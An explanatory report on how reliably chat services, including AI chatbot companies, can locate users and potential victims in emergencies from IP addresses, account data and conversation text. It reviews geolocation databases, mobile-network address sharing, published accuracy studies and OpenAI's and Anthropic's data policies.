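# How reliably users and potential victims can be located from IP addresses and conversations

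## Whom to locate, how precisely, and why

Online services regularly estimate where their users are, for example to show local search results or to detect logins from unexpected countries. The usual method is IP geolocation, which looks up a user's IP address, the number that identifies their internet connection, in a database that pairs such numbers with places. Users also reveal their location in what they write. A service may need both kinds of evidence when a message suggests that someone is about to be hurt. Police forces and emergency services each work within a fixed territory, and a warning does the most good when it reaches the one that covers the potential victim's location. Companies that run AI chatbots face this problem with users all over the world, many of whom write to the chatbot about private matters.

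In an invented case, a man in Leeds, in northern England, types into a chatbot on his phone at 1:40 on a Sunday morning that he is going to hurt his former partner. He gives her first name and writes that she thinks she's safe "up there". She lives in Glasgow, in Scotland. His phone is on a mobile network whose operator routes his traffic to the public internet through equipment in London.

Several steps have to succeed before anyone helps her. Software, or a person checking what it flagged, has to identify the message as serious. Someone then has to estimate a location from whatever data the service holds. The location determines which authority to contact, since each police force or emergency call centre covers its own area. Finally, that authority has to find a specific person, which requires at least a full name or an exact address.

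Suppose the service looks up the man's IP address, gets "London" and rings the Metropolitan Police, which covers most of the capital. The officer who answers has a woman's first name, no address, and a suspect who isn't in London. With luck, the force works out during the night that the case belongs elsewhere. It might instead search its own records, find nobody who fits, and stop.

A former emergency dispatcher, writing for Police1, an American news site for police officers, expects much the same problems. A chat service often has no address to give a dispatcher, and looking up an IP address, perhaps from a hotel's Wi-Fi or a borrowed device, doesn't supply one. The alert has to reach the right call centre in the right county, and the dispatcher who receives it needs a way to call back. Software that mistakes a song lyric for a suicide note would send police to someone's house unnecessarily.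 The former dispatcher also points out that general chatbots can't call or text 911, the American emergency number. A company's staff can still phone for help, but they face the same difficulties.

### Three places that are easy to confuse

The call to London failed because it treated three places as one.

London is the exit point, where the man's traffic joins the public internet. An IP address is direct evidence only of the exit point. The man himself is in Leeds. On a home broadband line, the user and the exit point are often close together, so they are easily confused. The threatened person is in Glasgow, and only the man's words, not the technical data from the man's phone, give any indication of that. The phrase "up there" is weak evidence.

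Which of these locations matters depends on what the authority is meant to do. Police need his location in Leeds to stop him and hers in Glasgow to warn or protect her. Both tasks also depend on timing. The drive from Leeds to Glasgow takes roughly four hours, so even if police pinpoint his flat at 1:40, he may already be on the road when officers arrive at three.

Someone who threatens suicide poses an easier problem, because the user and the person in danger are in the same place. The dispatcher in Police1 has this case in mind, and one remedy in the article reflects it. Users would create a "safety profile" with a verified phone number, a home address and emergency contacts, and agree to share it in a crisis. This could almost completely solve the problem of locating a suicidal person who wants help. It would do little about the man in Leeds, because he has no reason to sign up and the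 profile would give his own address.

### Four grades of precision

An estimate of any of these places can come in four grades:

- Country: enough to show a user the right emergency number or helpline, and to choose a national authority.
- Region (a state, a province or something comparable): enough to choose a state or regional police force.
- Locality (a town or city): usually enough to choose a local police force or emergency call centre, which can then look for a person by name.
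- Street address: enough to send someone to the door.

How precisely the service needs to locate someone depends partly on how a country organises its police. One force covers the whole of Scotland, so knowing that the former partner is in Scotland is enough to choose the right force for her. Knowing only that the man is in England is nearly useless, because England has around forty territorial forces. If she had moved to Dublin, the service would need police in a different country, and locating him more precisely would not reveal that.

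A more precise estimate can be worse. If a man is in Leeds, "London" is wrong but "United Kingdom" is right. Databases often attach map coordinates to a guess at the city, and anyone who doesn't know this could mistake a pin on a map for a street address. If a service can trust its estimate only at the country level, it is probably better to report the country, with the reasons for that estimate, than the most precise location the lookup returns.

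### What an IP address is

In IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing system, an IP address is four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 192.0.2.1. That allows about 4.3 billion addresses (2^32), which turned out to be too few. The newer version, IPv6, uses much longer addresses, and both versions are now in use.

Data crosses the internet in small packets, each carrying the IP address it came from and the one it is going to. A chatbot's server needs a return address to send its answer, so the service always sees some IP address, whatever the user's privacy settings.

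The IP address an AI company receives may not be the user's. Duck.ai, a chat product run by the search company DuckDuckGo, relays users' messages to the companies whose AI models answer them, but doesn't pass on users' IP addresses. It shares a guess at the user's city only if the user turns on a setting that is off by default. If the man in Leeds had typed his message there, the company behind the model would not have had his IP address to look up.

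An IP address is a number that networks use to deliver packets, and it contains no street, town or coordinates. A global body gives blocks of addresses to five regional registries, which distribute them to internet providers and large institutions. The providers then lend them to customers. Linking an address to a physical place requires knowing where the provider uses that block. Companies that sell geolocation databases have to work this out, with mixed success.

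A provider also typically assigns an IP address to a customer's router for a limited period and may then give it to somebody else, although many providers try to give the same customer the same address each time. The man in Leeds can change his IP address by walking out of range of his home Wi-Fi, because his phone then switches to the mobile network. An IP address is therefore of little use in tracing a person unless the service also recorded exactly when the address was in use. Everyone in a household may also appear under the family router's single address.

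With satellite positioning, such as GPS, the phone calculates its own position from satellite signals, to within a few metres under an open sky. The position stays on the phone until an app asks for it and the user agrees, whereas a service receives the user's IP address automatically but can infer only a rough location from it.

"Device location" covers more than GPS. When a website asks a browser for the user's position, the browser may estimate it from satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks or mobile masts, or the IP address, and it returns the position with an estimate of its accuracy. A laptop's device location can therefore be just the result of an IP lookup. Users can also deliberately make the location less precise. For example, Google's Chrome browser on Android phones lets them share only an approximate position with a website.

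### The signals a chat service may hold

Besides the IP address, a chat service may have the user's billing country, phone number, account settings and device location, as well as the conversation. Each helps answer a slightly different question, and several are out of date by the time anyone needs them.

| Signal | What it bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | The exit point at the moment of the message | The user may be in another city or country |
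| Account and billing country | Where the user lived or banked when signing up | People move and keep the old card |
| Phone number | The country that issued the number | People keep their numbers when they emigrate |
| Language and time-zone settings | A broad band of countries | Many countries share a language, and Leeds, London and Glasgow share a time zone |
| Device location, if the user permits it | Where the device is | Often missing, sometimes deliberately approximate |
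| The text of the conversation | The user, the threatened person or anyone else | It may be old, joking or fictional |

The first four rows are fairly reliable for identifying the man in Leeds as being in the United Kingdom, but not for locating him more precisely. Only the last row is relevant to the woman in Glasgow.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic collect

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, both publish descriptions of the user data they collect. According to the May 18 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company automatically receives a user's IP address, time zone and country, and it collects names, contact details and payment information from account holders. It uses the IP address and similar information to determine "the general area" from which a device connects, for security and to improve its answers. Users of some features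 can also share a more precise location from the device, such as GPS. OpenAI updated the policy on September 10, 2026 without changing the location clause, and its *EU privacy policy*, updated in August, has the same clause. OpenAI doesn't specify how precise the "general area" is, so it could mean a country or a city.

Device location in ChatGPT is optional and off by default, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and on phones a user may be able to share an approximate position while withholding the precise one. The trade site The Keyword reports that ChatGPT deletes the precise location after each response, but that the names of restaurants and venues in the response stay in the chat history. If that's right, a reviewer who opened the man's conversation an hour later would find no coordinates, even if he had shared them, but might find the name of a takeaway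 near his flat. ChatGPT can also draw on saved memories, and OpenAI's help page gives the example of a user who once mentioned living in San Francisco. A home town stored that way could be very useful in an emergency, but it could also be years out of date.

Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*, a help page as it stood in November 2025, describes two uses of the IP address. Anthropic may estimate a user's city or region for features such as local web search, and users can turn this off. It also infers a country or region from the IP address "and other signals" to enforce its terms and prevent abuse, and nobody can turn that off. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my team members' location?* has the same rule for business plans. The inference Anthropic always makes is therefore the coarser one, which would place the man in the right country and probably no closer. Anthropic still receives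 the IP address itself, and a finer lookup would be technically easy. The help pages don't specify whether its safety staff would run one in an emergency.

Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), a February 2025 version that the company has since replaced, contains the fullest list of the company's signals. The list includes name, email address, phone number, payment information, time-zone setting, and the user's mobile operator or internet provider. A careful reader can tell from the operator's name that a message came over a mobile network, where the exit point may be far from the user. The name also identifies the company whose records could connect the IP address to a customer.

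Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, found that an August 2025 revision of Anthropic's privacy policy added device location to the data the company collects automatically. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* instead describes it as a location that users choose to share. Both accounts can be true if users make that choice through a phone permission. The February 2025 policy already made automatic collection depend on "device or browser permissions".

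In July 2026 Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may ask users to verify their age or identity, and may then collect an image of a government identity document and the information on it. This is according to a comparison of the two versions by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The change could matter more for finding a person than anything described above, because some identity documents, such as British driving licences, carry the holder's home address. However, only some users will ever receive such a request, and the address on a licence can be old. The most recent version of the policy, in force since September 10, 2026, mainly rewrites the provisions for South Korea, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*.

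Both companies also reserve the right to share data. OpenAI may share it with government authorities or other third parties to protect the safety of its users or the public. Anthropic's July text, as quoted in ConductAtlas's comparison, allows disclosure to law enforcement if the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person". Neither clause specifies how sure the company must be of a person's location before it chooses which authority to contact.

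Almost everything on these lists concerns the user. The closest exception is OpenAI's optional upload of a user's phone contacts, which can include people who have never used its services and might well include a former partner. OpenAI says the upload is for finding contacts who also use its services, and doesn't mention emergencies. A British mobile number would also suggest only that someone is in the United Kingdom, not that they are in Glasgow.

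## How an IP address is matched to a place, and how often the match is right

Landline numbers traditionally indicated a location. APNIC's *Where are you?*, an article from the registry that distributes IP addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, explains that every Australian number starts with 61, usually followed by an area code, and that the next digits often identified the local exchange. IP addresses have no such hierarchy, so two neighbouring blocks of addresses can be in use on different continents with nothing in the numbers to indicate it.

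A geolocation database is a table that a company compiles. Each row pairs a prefix, which is a block of consecutive addresses, with one place, usually given as a country, region, city and pair of map coordinates. For example, a row could pair Leeds with 192.0.2.0/24, the standard notation for the 256 addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. To look up a user, software finds the row whose prefix contains the user's address and reads the place from it. The company's main difficulty is deciding which place to assign to each prefix.

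### The evidence behind a database

The most basic evidence is the registries' records of who holds each prefix and in which country. In *IP geolocation accuracy*, MaxMind, an American company that sells one of the most widely used databases, attributes much of the accuracy of country estimates to these records. Most internet providers serve only one country, but MaxMind warns programmers in its documentation that the registered country can be wrong for a given user.

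Registry records are much less reliable for cities. Klein, Wang and Bustamante (2026) warn in *Overconfident Coordinates*, a study of how to locate routers (the machines that pass packets along), that a database entry can reflect where a company is registered or has its headquarters, which may be far from its equipment. The records also go out of date. IPv4 addresses are scarce, so networks buy and sell them. In an example from *Report from the IAB Workshop on IP Address Geolocation* (Iyengar, Livingood and Pauly, 2026), a block moves from a provider in Asia to one in Europe, but some databases may still list it in Asia for weeks or months. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that considers the internet's long-term technical design, held the workshop in December 2025. The report records what participants said, without checking it or claiming that they agreed.

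A provider knows best where it uses its addresses, and it can publish this in a geofeed. RFC 8805 defines a geofeed as a plain text file in which each line gives the country, region and city for one prefix, or block of addresses. RFC 9632 adds a way for others to find the file and to check, with a cryptographic signature, that it comes from the holder of the addresses. The signature doesn't guarantee that the contents are accurate, and workshop participants complained that some entries are out of date and others deliberately wrong. The format also can't list several places for one prefix, so a provider that uses one all over Yorkshire might just write "Leeds". It has no field for uncertainty or an expiry date.

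Many networks don't publish geofeeds. Klein and colleagues found geofeed entries for only 0.91% of the 52,784 router addresses they examined. The share could be quite different for the addresses that providers assign to customers.

Router names also provide clues, because engineers often include an airport code or a city abbreviation in them. Klein and colleagues could extract such a hint for 18.56% of the same addresses. If packets to a user pass through a router with "lba" in its name, the code for Leeds Bradford Airport, the user may be near Leeds. These hints can also be wrong. Leung and Gasser (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, describe a router whose name contains "mct" where its operator normally puts an airport code. MCT is the code for the airport in Muscat, Oman, but their measurements show the router is in North America.

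Reports from devices are probably the best evidence for a city. If a weather app has permission to use a phone's GPS, the app's maker can record the phone's position and IP address at the same moment. Enough of these pairs show where a provider uses a prefix. The Week's *How an internet mapping glitch turned this Kansas farm into digital hell*, an excerpt from a 2016 investigation by the journalist Kashmir Hill for the news site Fusion, mentions this method and a more laborious one, in which a company drives around looking for open Wi-Fi networks and notes the IP address of each. According to MaxMind, geolocation companies may also check an address's country with traceroutes, which list the routers on the way to it, and with their own data about where networks are in use. Workshop participants noted that the companies keep their methods secret, which makes the databases hard to assess from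 outside, and also objected to the secrecy on privacy grounds.

### What a delay can rule out

Companies can also measure how quickly an address replies. A signal in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server sends a small test packet to an address and the reply arrives *t* milliseconds later. The signal has travelled there and back, so the one-way trip took about *t*/2 milliseconds at most, and the distance *d* has an upper limit:

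*d* ≤ 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* kilometres

A 20 ms round trip means the target is within about 2,000 km. If the measurement is made from London, the target can't be in New York but could be in most parts of Europe.

The reply time gives only a maximum distance to the target. The target is usually much closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and busy equipment adds delay. The company learns almost nothing from a slow reply, since it could come from a distant machine or an overloaded one nearby.

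A faster reply narrows down the target's location more. Glasgow is about 550 km from London in a straight line, so a reply from Glasgow to a server in London takes at least 5.5 ms. If the reply takes 4 ms, the target is within 400 km of the server, which excludes Glasgow but not Leeds. Each server's reply time gives a circle around that server, and the target has to be in the area where the circles from all the servers overlap. Leung and Gasser, who work for the geolocation company IPinfo, can measure from its more than 1,300 servers in over 600 cities.

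This method is good at catching false claims about location. Leung and Gasser checked "looking glasses", servers from which network operators let the public test connections. Nine of the 18 operators had at least one server that could not have been where they said it was. One operator advertised a looking glass in London, but the company hosting the server said it was in Sydney.

Klein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole routes. In one example, packets travelled from South Africa to Hawaii, and the databases placed two consecutive routers in São Paulo and Miami. The round-trip time grew by only 3 ms between them, which allows a distance of about 300 km. The cities are about 6,500 km apart, which would add at least 65 ms, so at least one of the database entries was almost certainly wrong.

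Measuring the delay locates only the machine that replies. If a company sent test packets to the IP address of the man in Leeds, any reply would probably come from his operator's equipment in London, so even a perfect measurement would confirm the wrong city.

### Four meanings of "location"

Even a correct entry can mislead, because the companies and networks that supply the data can mean different things by a location. Iyengar and colleagues list four possible meanings: the physical location of a user, the exit point, the location of the network's equipment, or the legal jurisdiction associated with the network.

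The man's mobile operator could truthfully enter "London" in its geofeed, meaning his exit point. A chat company that took this for his physical location would call the wrong police force. Geofeeds have no field to show whether an entry refers to the exit point or the user's location.

### Why one place per prefix causes error

A prefix can cover users in several towns, but the database gives them all the same place. If two users of a prefix are *D* kilometres apart, the distances from any point to the two of them add up to at least *D*, so wherever the company puts its point, at least one user is *D*/2 or more away. If one prefix serves both Leeds and London, which are about 270 km apart, the database must be wrong by at least 135 km for somebody. Better measurements can't fix this unless the company splits the prefix, and splitting it doesn't help if the provider assigns the addresses without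 regard to place.

*Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a single prefix covers a wide area. For every prefix with at least two known locations in their data, the researchers calculated the greatest distance between any two. Depending on the database, 32–40% of prefixes spanned more than 100 km and 9–14% more than 500 km. On mobile networks, about 70% spanned more than 100 km, because operators share addresses among subscribers over wide areas. The data cover only a sample of users, so the full spans are probably larger.

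### What an accuracy radius claims

MaxMind supplies an "accuracy radius" with its coordinates. According to MaxMind's *IP geolocation data*, this radius ranges from 5 km to hundreds of kilometres. Even a circle with a 5 km radius covers almost 80 square kilometres, which can hold many thousands of homes. The company says that nobody should use its data to find a household.

MaxMind says on its blog that the user is "more likely than not" to be inside the circle. The documentation of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, gives MaxMind's confidence as 67%. At that confidence level, the circle should miss about one user in three.

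MaxMind also warns on its blog that a user is no more likely to be at the centre of the circle than anywhere else in it. If every spot in a circle of radius *R* is equally likely, the chance of being within *r* of the centre is (*r*/*R*)². For a 50 km radius, the chance of being within 10 km of the pin at the centre is 4%. This is a simplification, because people cluster in towns and MaxMind's *GeoIP and GeoLite Web Services Documentation* says that its locations are often near the centre of the population. Still, a pin is a poor guide to which police force to call. In the blog's example, a customer whose pin is near Springfield, Massachusetts, with a 50 km radius, may be near Hartford, Connecticut. A 50 km circle around Leeds includes parts of at least four English police forces' areas.

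### The farm in Kansas

The best-known geolocation failure involved IP addresses that MaxMind could match only to the United States as a whole. In 2002, the company wanted to assign them a default point in the middle of the country. It chose 38° north, 97° west because those coordinates were rounder than the geographic centre's. That point is in the front yard of a farmhouse near Potwin, Kansas, a two-hour drive from the real centre.

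By 2016 more than 600 million IP addresses, about a seventh of all possible IPv4 addresses, had that default location, according to Hill's investigation in The Week. Around 5,000 companies used MaxMind's data, and people who looked up a scammer's IP address often saw a pin on one house. Joyce Taylor, who owned the farm, and her tenants received visits from FBI agents, federal marshals, tax collectors and angry strangers. Police came looking for runaway children, and ambulances came for suicidal veterans. The county sheriff eventually put up a sign telling people to stay away from the house and call him instead.

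MaxMind's co-founder Thomas Mather told Hill that the company had always advertised its data as accurate to a city or ZIP code, and that it hadn't occurred to anyone there that people would use it to find households. After she contacted him, MaxMind moved its default points to bodies of water. The problem continued for a while because every customer had to update its own copy, and Mather said some did so only every few months. Hill's follow-up, Splinter's *Visit the Kansas farm that accidentally became the digital center*, reports that the tenants sued. Their lawyer said visits were still happening months after Hill's first article, according to Ars Technica's *Kansas couple sues IP mapping firm*.

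The ambulance calls matter most for a chat service. The crew went to a farm that had nothing to do with the call while a veteran was in danger somewhere else. Returning no location would probably have been safer, because somebody would then have had to look for other evidence.

MaxMind now leaves out location details it can't support. MaxMind's *Geolocation accuracy* gives the example of a mobile address used across Massachusetts, for which the company would return the state but no city. Whether this protects people depends on how other companies use the data. FlowingData's *When geolocation makes everyone think you stole their phone* (2019) summarises a later investigation by Hill of a home in South Africa where people kept turning up to look for stolen property. Mapping sites and phone-finding services had displayed MaxMind's coordinates as exact locations and ignored the radius.

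### A test of four databases

Researchers have long doubted these databases. In 2011, Ingmar Poese and colleagues found median errors ranging from tens to hundreds of kilometres, according to Nabi and colleagues. Later evaluations mostly used fixed broadband connections in North America and Europe, so they revealed little about phones or other regions.

Nabi and colleagues took IP addresses whose physical locations they already knew, looked each one up in four databases, and measured the distance between the listed location and the real one. Their 37,302 observations cover 175 countries and come from two sources. RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices that volunteers host, supplied 16,010. Giga, a UNICEF project that measures internet connections at schools, supplied the other 21,292, from 4,872 schools in 27 countries. Many schools appear several times with different IP addresses.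 For the schools, an AI agent searched the web to classify each network operator as mobile, fixed, both or satellite, and one of the researchers checked and corrected the results.

The table gives the median error, so half of the errors were smaller and half were larger.

| Database | Version tested | Fixed networks | Mobile networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP2Location | Commercial | 3 km | 186 km |
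| IPinfo | Commercial | 8 km | 179 km |
| MaxMind | Free | 13 km | 204 km |
| DB-IP | Free | 16 km | 207 km |

On fixed networks, the typical result is accurate enough to choose a local police force in many places, but about one lookup in ten was wrong by hundreds of kilometres. On mobile networks, all four databases are about equally inaccurate. Paying more doesn't seem to help much. The commercial version of IP2Location had the same median error on mobile networks as the free one, 186 km, and its overall median error was only 2 km lower.

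Errors also varied widely by region. Depending on the database, they exceeded 100 km for 66–72% of observations in Africa, 53–61% in Asia, 43–46% in Oceania, 8–22% in the Americas and 9–20% in Europe.

The databases were much better at identifying countries, each choosing the wrong one for fewer than 1% of observations. Many of the mistakes were between neighbours, such as Germany and France. Mistakes also clustered in particular prefixes. IP2Location and MaxMind each placed 167 observations from satellite connections in Fiji in the United States. Since 1% of the sample is 373 observations, this group accounts for a large part of both databases' wrong-country errors.

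The true position was outside the circle given by MaxMind's accuracy radius for 51% of observations, compared with the roughly 33% that a 67% confidence level would imply. In the worst tenth of cases, the error was at least ten times the stated radius. The researchers tested only MaxMind's free database, and its paid products may do better.

Nabi and colleagues attribute much of the error to coarse prefixes. They compared each database's prefixes with the address blocks that networks announce to one another to route traffic. In three of the four databases, the median error was highest where the database's prefix was larger than the announced block. These larger prefixes were two to three times as common in the Global South, the paper's term for most of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They recommend treating prefix size as a limit on how accurate each lookup can be.

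That advice seems unreliable for phones. An appendix to the paper separates mobile from fixed networks, and the pattern mostly disappears on mobile networks. Three of the four databases had larger median errors there for prefixes finer than the announced block than for coarser ones. MaxMind's median error was 353 km for the finer prefixes and 217 km for the coarser ones. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as country, but a narrow prefix doesn't guarantee an accurate location for a phone.

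### Who is missing from the sample

The sample contains no travellers, because measuring devices and schools stay in one place. The researchers also removed any address that appeared at more than one site, because such addresses probably belong to VPNs or to equipment that puts many subscribers behind one address. Removing them was sensible, since they have no single correct location to test against. But many phone users are behind shared addresses, so the results probably overstate the databases' accuracy.

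The mobile figures come overwhelmingly from the 27 countries in the school data, because 1,436 of the mobile sites are schools and only 124 are RIPE Atlas devices. RIPE Atlas, which is densest in Europe and North America, supplies most of the fixed connections. The difference in accuracy between mobile and fixed networks therefore partly reflects differences between countries. Those don't explain all of it, because James Saxon and Nick Feamster had already found poor results for mobile networks in three US cities. Still, the median error of around 190 km is a weak guide to the likely error for a phone in Leeds.

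Some of the bias may be in the opposite direction. Many of the schools are probably rural, while chatbot users in the same countries may live mostly in cities, where databases tend to do better. The locations treated as true are also imperfect. About 1.5% of RIPE Atlas devices have misreported positions, and the school coordinates typically come from education ministries, without independent checks in most countries. All the data come from about one month in early 2026.

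### MaxMind's own figures

MaxMind's *GeoIP® accuracy comparison for locations worldwide* reports tests of the company's paid database against web users whose locations it already knows. These are some of the results:

| Country | City given, within 50 km | City given, more than 50 km off | No city given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Uganda | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| United Kingdom | 70% | 21% | 9% |
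| United States | 62% | 31% | 6% |
| Nigeria | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| France | 54% | 13% | 32% |
| Finland | 36% | 17% | 47% |

Nigeria and France have similar scores in the first column, but they would cause different problems. MaxMind gives no city for about a third of French addresses, which at least signals that another source is needed. It almost always gives a city for Nigerian addresses, but the city is often more than 50 km off. When MaxMind names a city, it is within 50 km about 81% of the time in France, 77% in the United Kingdom and 58% in Nigeria. Singapore's near-perfect score mainly reflects its size, since the whole country fits within a circle of 50 km radius.

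The table shows little of the gap between rich and poor regions that *Lost in the Prefix* found. Uganda, Ghana and Kenya all score higher than the United Kingdom. The difference from the paper could come from the paid database, from testing web users instead of schools, or from how MaxMind chose its test users, which the page doesn't explain. If MaxMind finds those users in much the same way as it collects the data for its database, the scores are too high.

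MaxMind claims 99.8% accuracy for countries. It estimates about 80% for American states, so a lookup would give the wrong state for roughly one American user in five.

### Servers are harder to locate

The looking-glass study gives much worse numbers. After removing the servers whose advertised locations were impossible, Leung and Gasser looked up the rest in databases from four companies as of September 2026. These are the shares of IPv4 addresses that each company's paid database put in the right place:

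| Database | Right country | Right city |
|---|---|---|
| IPinfo | 95.7% | 78.3% |
| DB-IP | 64.7% | 30.4% |
| MaxMind | 58.7% | 16.0% |
| IP2Location | 56.3% | 27.4% |

Looking glasses are servers, often in data centres, where there are few phones to report a GPS position. MaxMind says it bases its locations on end users where possible, so this is a test of something its database isn't mainly for. The result doesn't show that MaxMind gets the country wrong for two users in five.

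There is also reason for some caution about IPinfo's lead, because its own employees ran the comparison and used its measurements to decide which servers' locations to trust. That check removed only 83 addresses, too few to explain a lead of 31 percentage points. But IPinfo may well use the same measuring network to build its database, which would give it an advantage on servers that respond to test packets. Even IPinfo's country score fell to 68.8% for IPv6 addresses.

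The study is relevant to a chat service mainly because some users connect through servers in data centres, as VPN customers do. It also shows the limits of comparing databases, because every database was more than 20 km off for 10% of the IPv4 addresses.

### How often the country is right for chat users

Nobody seems to have published a test of accuracy on chat users. Nabi and colleagues and MaxMind both put country accuracy above 99%, while Iyengar and colleagues report an estimate of more than 95% for geofeeds without explaining how it was reached. Nabi and colleagues' figure leaves out travellers and most shared addresses, and MaxMind says in its explainer that its own figure holds "especially when excluding VPN usage". Chat users travel and use VPNs, so the rate for them is probably lower.

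A service that relied on the IP address alone would contact the wrong country for 10 of every 1,000 serious alerts if the lookup were 99% accurate, and for 50 if it were 95% accurate. Repeating the lookup wouldn't catch these mistakes, because the database returns the same country for a prefix until the company changes the entry. For example, a user on one of the Fijian satellite connections could have written to a chatbot every day for a month, and MaxMind's free database could have placed every message in the United States.

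## Mobile networks, satellite links and travel

When the man in Leeds presses send, his phone transmits the message to a radio mast, probably within a few kilometres of him. The mast passes it to his operator's core network, the private network that checks subscriptions, meters usage and carries data between the masts and the internet. Equipment there sends each packet through a tunnel, which means wrapping it inside another packet addressed to a gateway that may be hundreds of kilometres away. After the gateway, carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT) equipment replaces the phone's internal address with a public one. The message joins the public internet only after that, at an exit point in London.

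The operator knows which mast the phone is using because it needs this to deliver calls, but it doesn't write that into the packets, so the chat service receives only the public address. Outsiders can't trace the route back to the mast either. In *Unraveling the Airalo Ecosystem*, Jang, Varvello and colleagues (2024) ran traceroutes from phones in ten countries. The tunnels didn't show up in the results, and the first machines detected were at the gateway's end.

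### One address for many subscribers

Operators use CGNAT because they don't have enough IPv4 addresses for all their customers. Each phone gets an internal address that works only inside the operator's network. Every connection has a port number between 0 and 65,535, which normally lets one device keep several connections apart. CGNAT equipment also uses these numbers to tell subscribers apart. For example, it might assign port 20,001 of the public address 192.0.2.1 to a phone in Leeds and port 20,002 to a phone in Brighton, and forward replies accordingly. A geolocation database has one entry for 192.0.2.1 and doesn't record ports, so it returns the same city for both phones.

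The number of ports limits how many customers can share an IP address. *A Multi-perspective Analysis of Carrier-Grade NAT Deployment* (Richter, Wohlfart and colleagues, 2016) describes a late-2015 survey of 75 internet providers, in which reported limits were as low as 512 simultaneous sessions per customer. If each session takes one port, an address with 65,536 ports can serve 128 customers who all use their full allowance. Few do, so an operator can put more than 128 customers behind one address.

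Richter and colleagues also measured how common CGNAT was. Some programs on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, accidentally revealed their internal addresses, and volunteers ran Netalyzr, a diagnostic tool that compared a device's own address with the one visible from outside. The researchers found CGNAT in more than 90% of mobile networks and in 17–18% of all networks that connect end users. These are shares of networks, not people, and most surveyed providers that used CGNAT did so for only some customers. However, the researchers designed their tests to undercount. *Inferring Carrier Grade NAT* (2018) applied other methods to data from 2014 to 2016 and found about 4,100 networks with CGNAT, six times as many as the most recent earlier studies.

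In October 2025, Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, published a newer study by Giotsas and Fayed, *One IP address, many users*. They write that an IPv4 address may now represent "hundreds or even thousands of users" because of CGNAT, VPNs and similar services. To detect such addresses, they first collected examples of each kind. They looked for internal addresses in traceroutes from over 9,000 RIPE Atlas devices, searched network names for abbreviations such as "cgnat", and subscribed to VPN services to see which addresses they received. These methods yielded more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 addresses with a single subscriber.

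Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues then trained a classifier on the behaviour of these addresses in a 1% sample of Cloudflare's web traffic. It relied mainly on variety, because hundreds of unrelated people use many different browsers and visit many different sites, whereas one busy machine tends to send similar requests repeatedly. The classifier was right for 98% of the addresses in the test set. Errors in the original labels could have inflated that score, but *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing* also reports 96% accuracy on separate data from proxies and a mobile operator.

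Brazil, India and the United States have the most CGNAT addresses, according to the same presentation, while Africa and Central and South-East Asia have the highest proportions. Africa also has by far the most distinct browser signatures per shared address. Because these signatures identify software rather than people, they are better for ranking regions than for estimating how many users share an address. One cause of the pattern is that North American and European organisations received the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses decades ago. Ipregistry's *Mobile IP Geolocation Really Is Worse*, a blog post by a company that sells geolocation data, puts Africa's allocation at about 120 million addresses for 1.4 billion people, or one address for every 12 people.

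A chat service could use a classifier like Cloudflare's to decide when to distrust the city in a lookup, but the classifier wouldn't show how far apart the people using an address are. Ipregistry gives the example of Kenyan subscribers in Kisumu, Eldoret and Mombasa whose traffic all exits in Nairobi. A lookup that returns Nairobi is wrong by about 265 km, 260 km and 440 km respectively. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but such distances are ordinary for mobile networks, where Nabi and colleagues found typical errors of about 190 km.

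### Phones and home broadband in the same cities

An older study, *GPS-Based Geolocation of Consumer IP Addresses* (Saxon and Feamster, 2021), compares mobile and fixed networks within the same cities, so it avoids the differences between countries that complicate Nabi and colleagues' results. It used location reports from smartphones within 40 miles of New York, Chicago and Philadelphia. Each report paired a GPS position with the phone's IP address at the time, which could belong to a mobile network or to somebody's Wi-Fi.

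On fixed lines, MaxMind's paid database had median errors of 2.6 km in New York, 3.3 km in Chicago and 4.0 km in Philadelphia. The databases located mobile addresses poorly in all three cities. AT&T sells both kinds of connection in Chicago, and its mobile addresses were much harder to locate than its fixed ones, so neither the city nor the company explains the difference.

For T-Mobile around New York, MaxMind's free database placed 87% of the reports at two points, one for New York and one for Newark, New Jersey. It placed another 11% at six points in Philadelphia, Providence, Boston and Washington. Only 18% of phones were within 10 km of their listed location, compared with 67% for Comcast's fixed lines. MaxMind did give almost all the entries at the New York and Newark points an accuracy radius of 200 km. But the two points are in different states, so someone relying on the listed location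 could contact the wrong state's police even when the user is nearby.

Users' movement hardly affected accuracy. On AT&T's mobile network, the median error was only about 2.5% larger for phones in motion than for the rest. The data suggest that operators didn't give each mast its own fixed set of public addresses. Saxon and Feamster point out that they could have, and that an IP address would then locate a phone quite precisely.

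The study also found that about 4–5% of its fixed-line reports from 2020 matched MaxMind's coordinates almost exactly, apparently because some apps had looked up the IP address and reported the result as the phone's position. Some of these points were in parks, where MaxMind puts default locations. If an app sends a chat service a "device location" obtained this way, the service could mistake it for evidence independent of the IP address.

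### What IPv6 changes

IPv6 has enough addresses for every phone to have its own, which removes the main reason for sharing them. Some providers in Richter and colleagues' survey already gave customers a public IPv6 address alongside a shared IPv4 one. Separate IPv6 addresses could make it much easier to distinguish two subscribers. They help less with locating subscribers, because IPv6 packets still have to pass through the operator's gateway, which can be just as far from the user as with IPv4.

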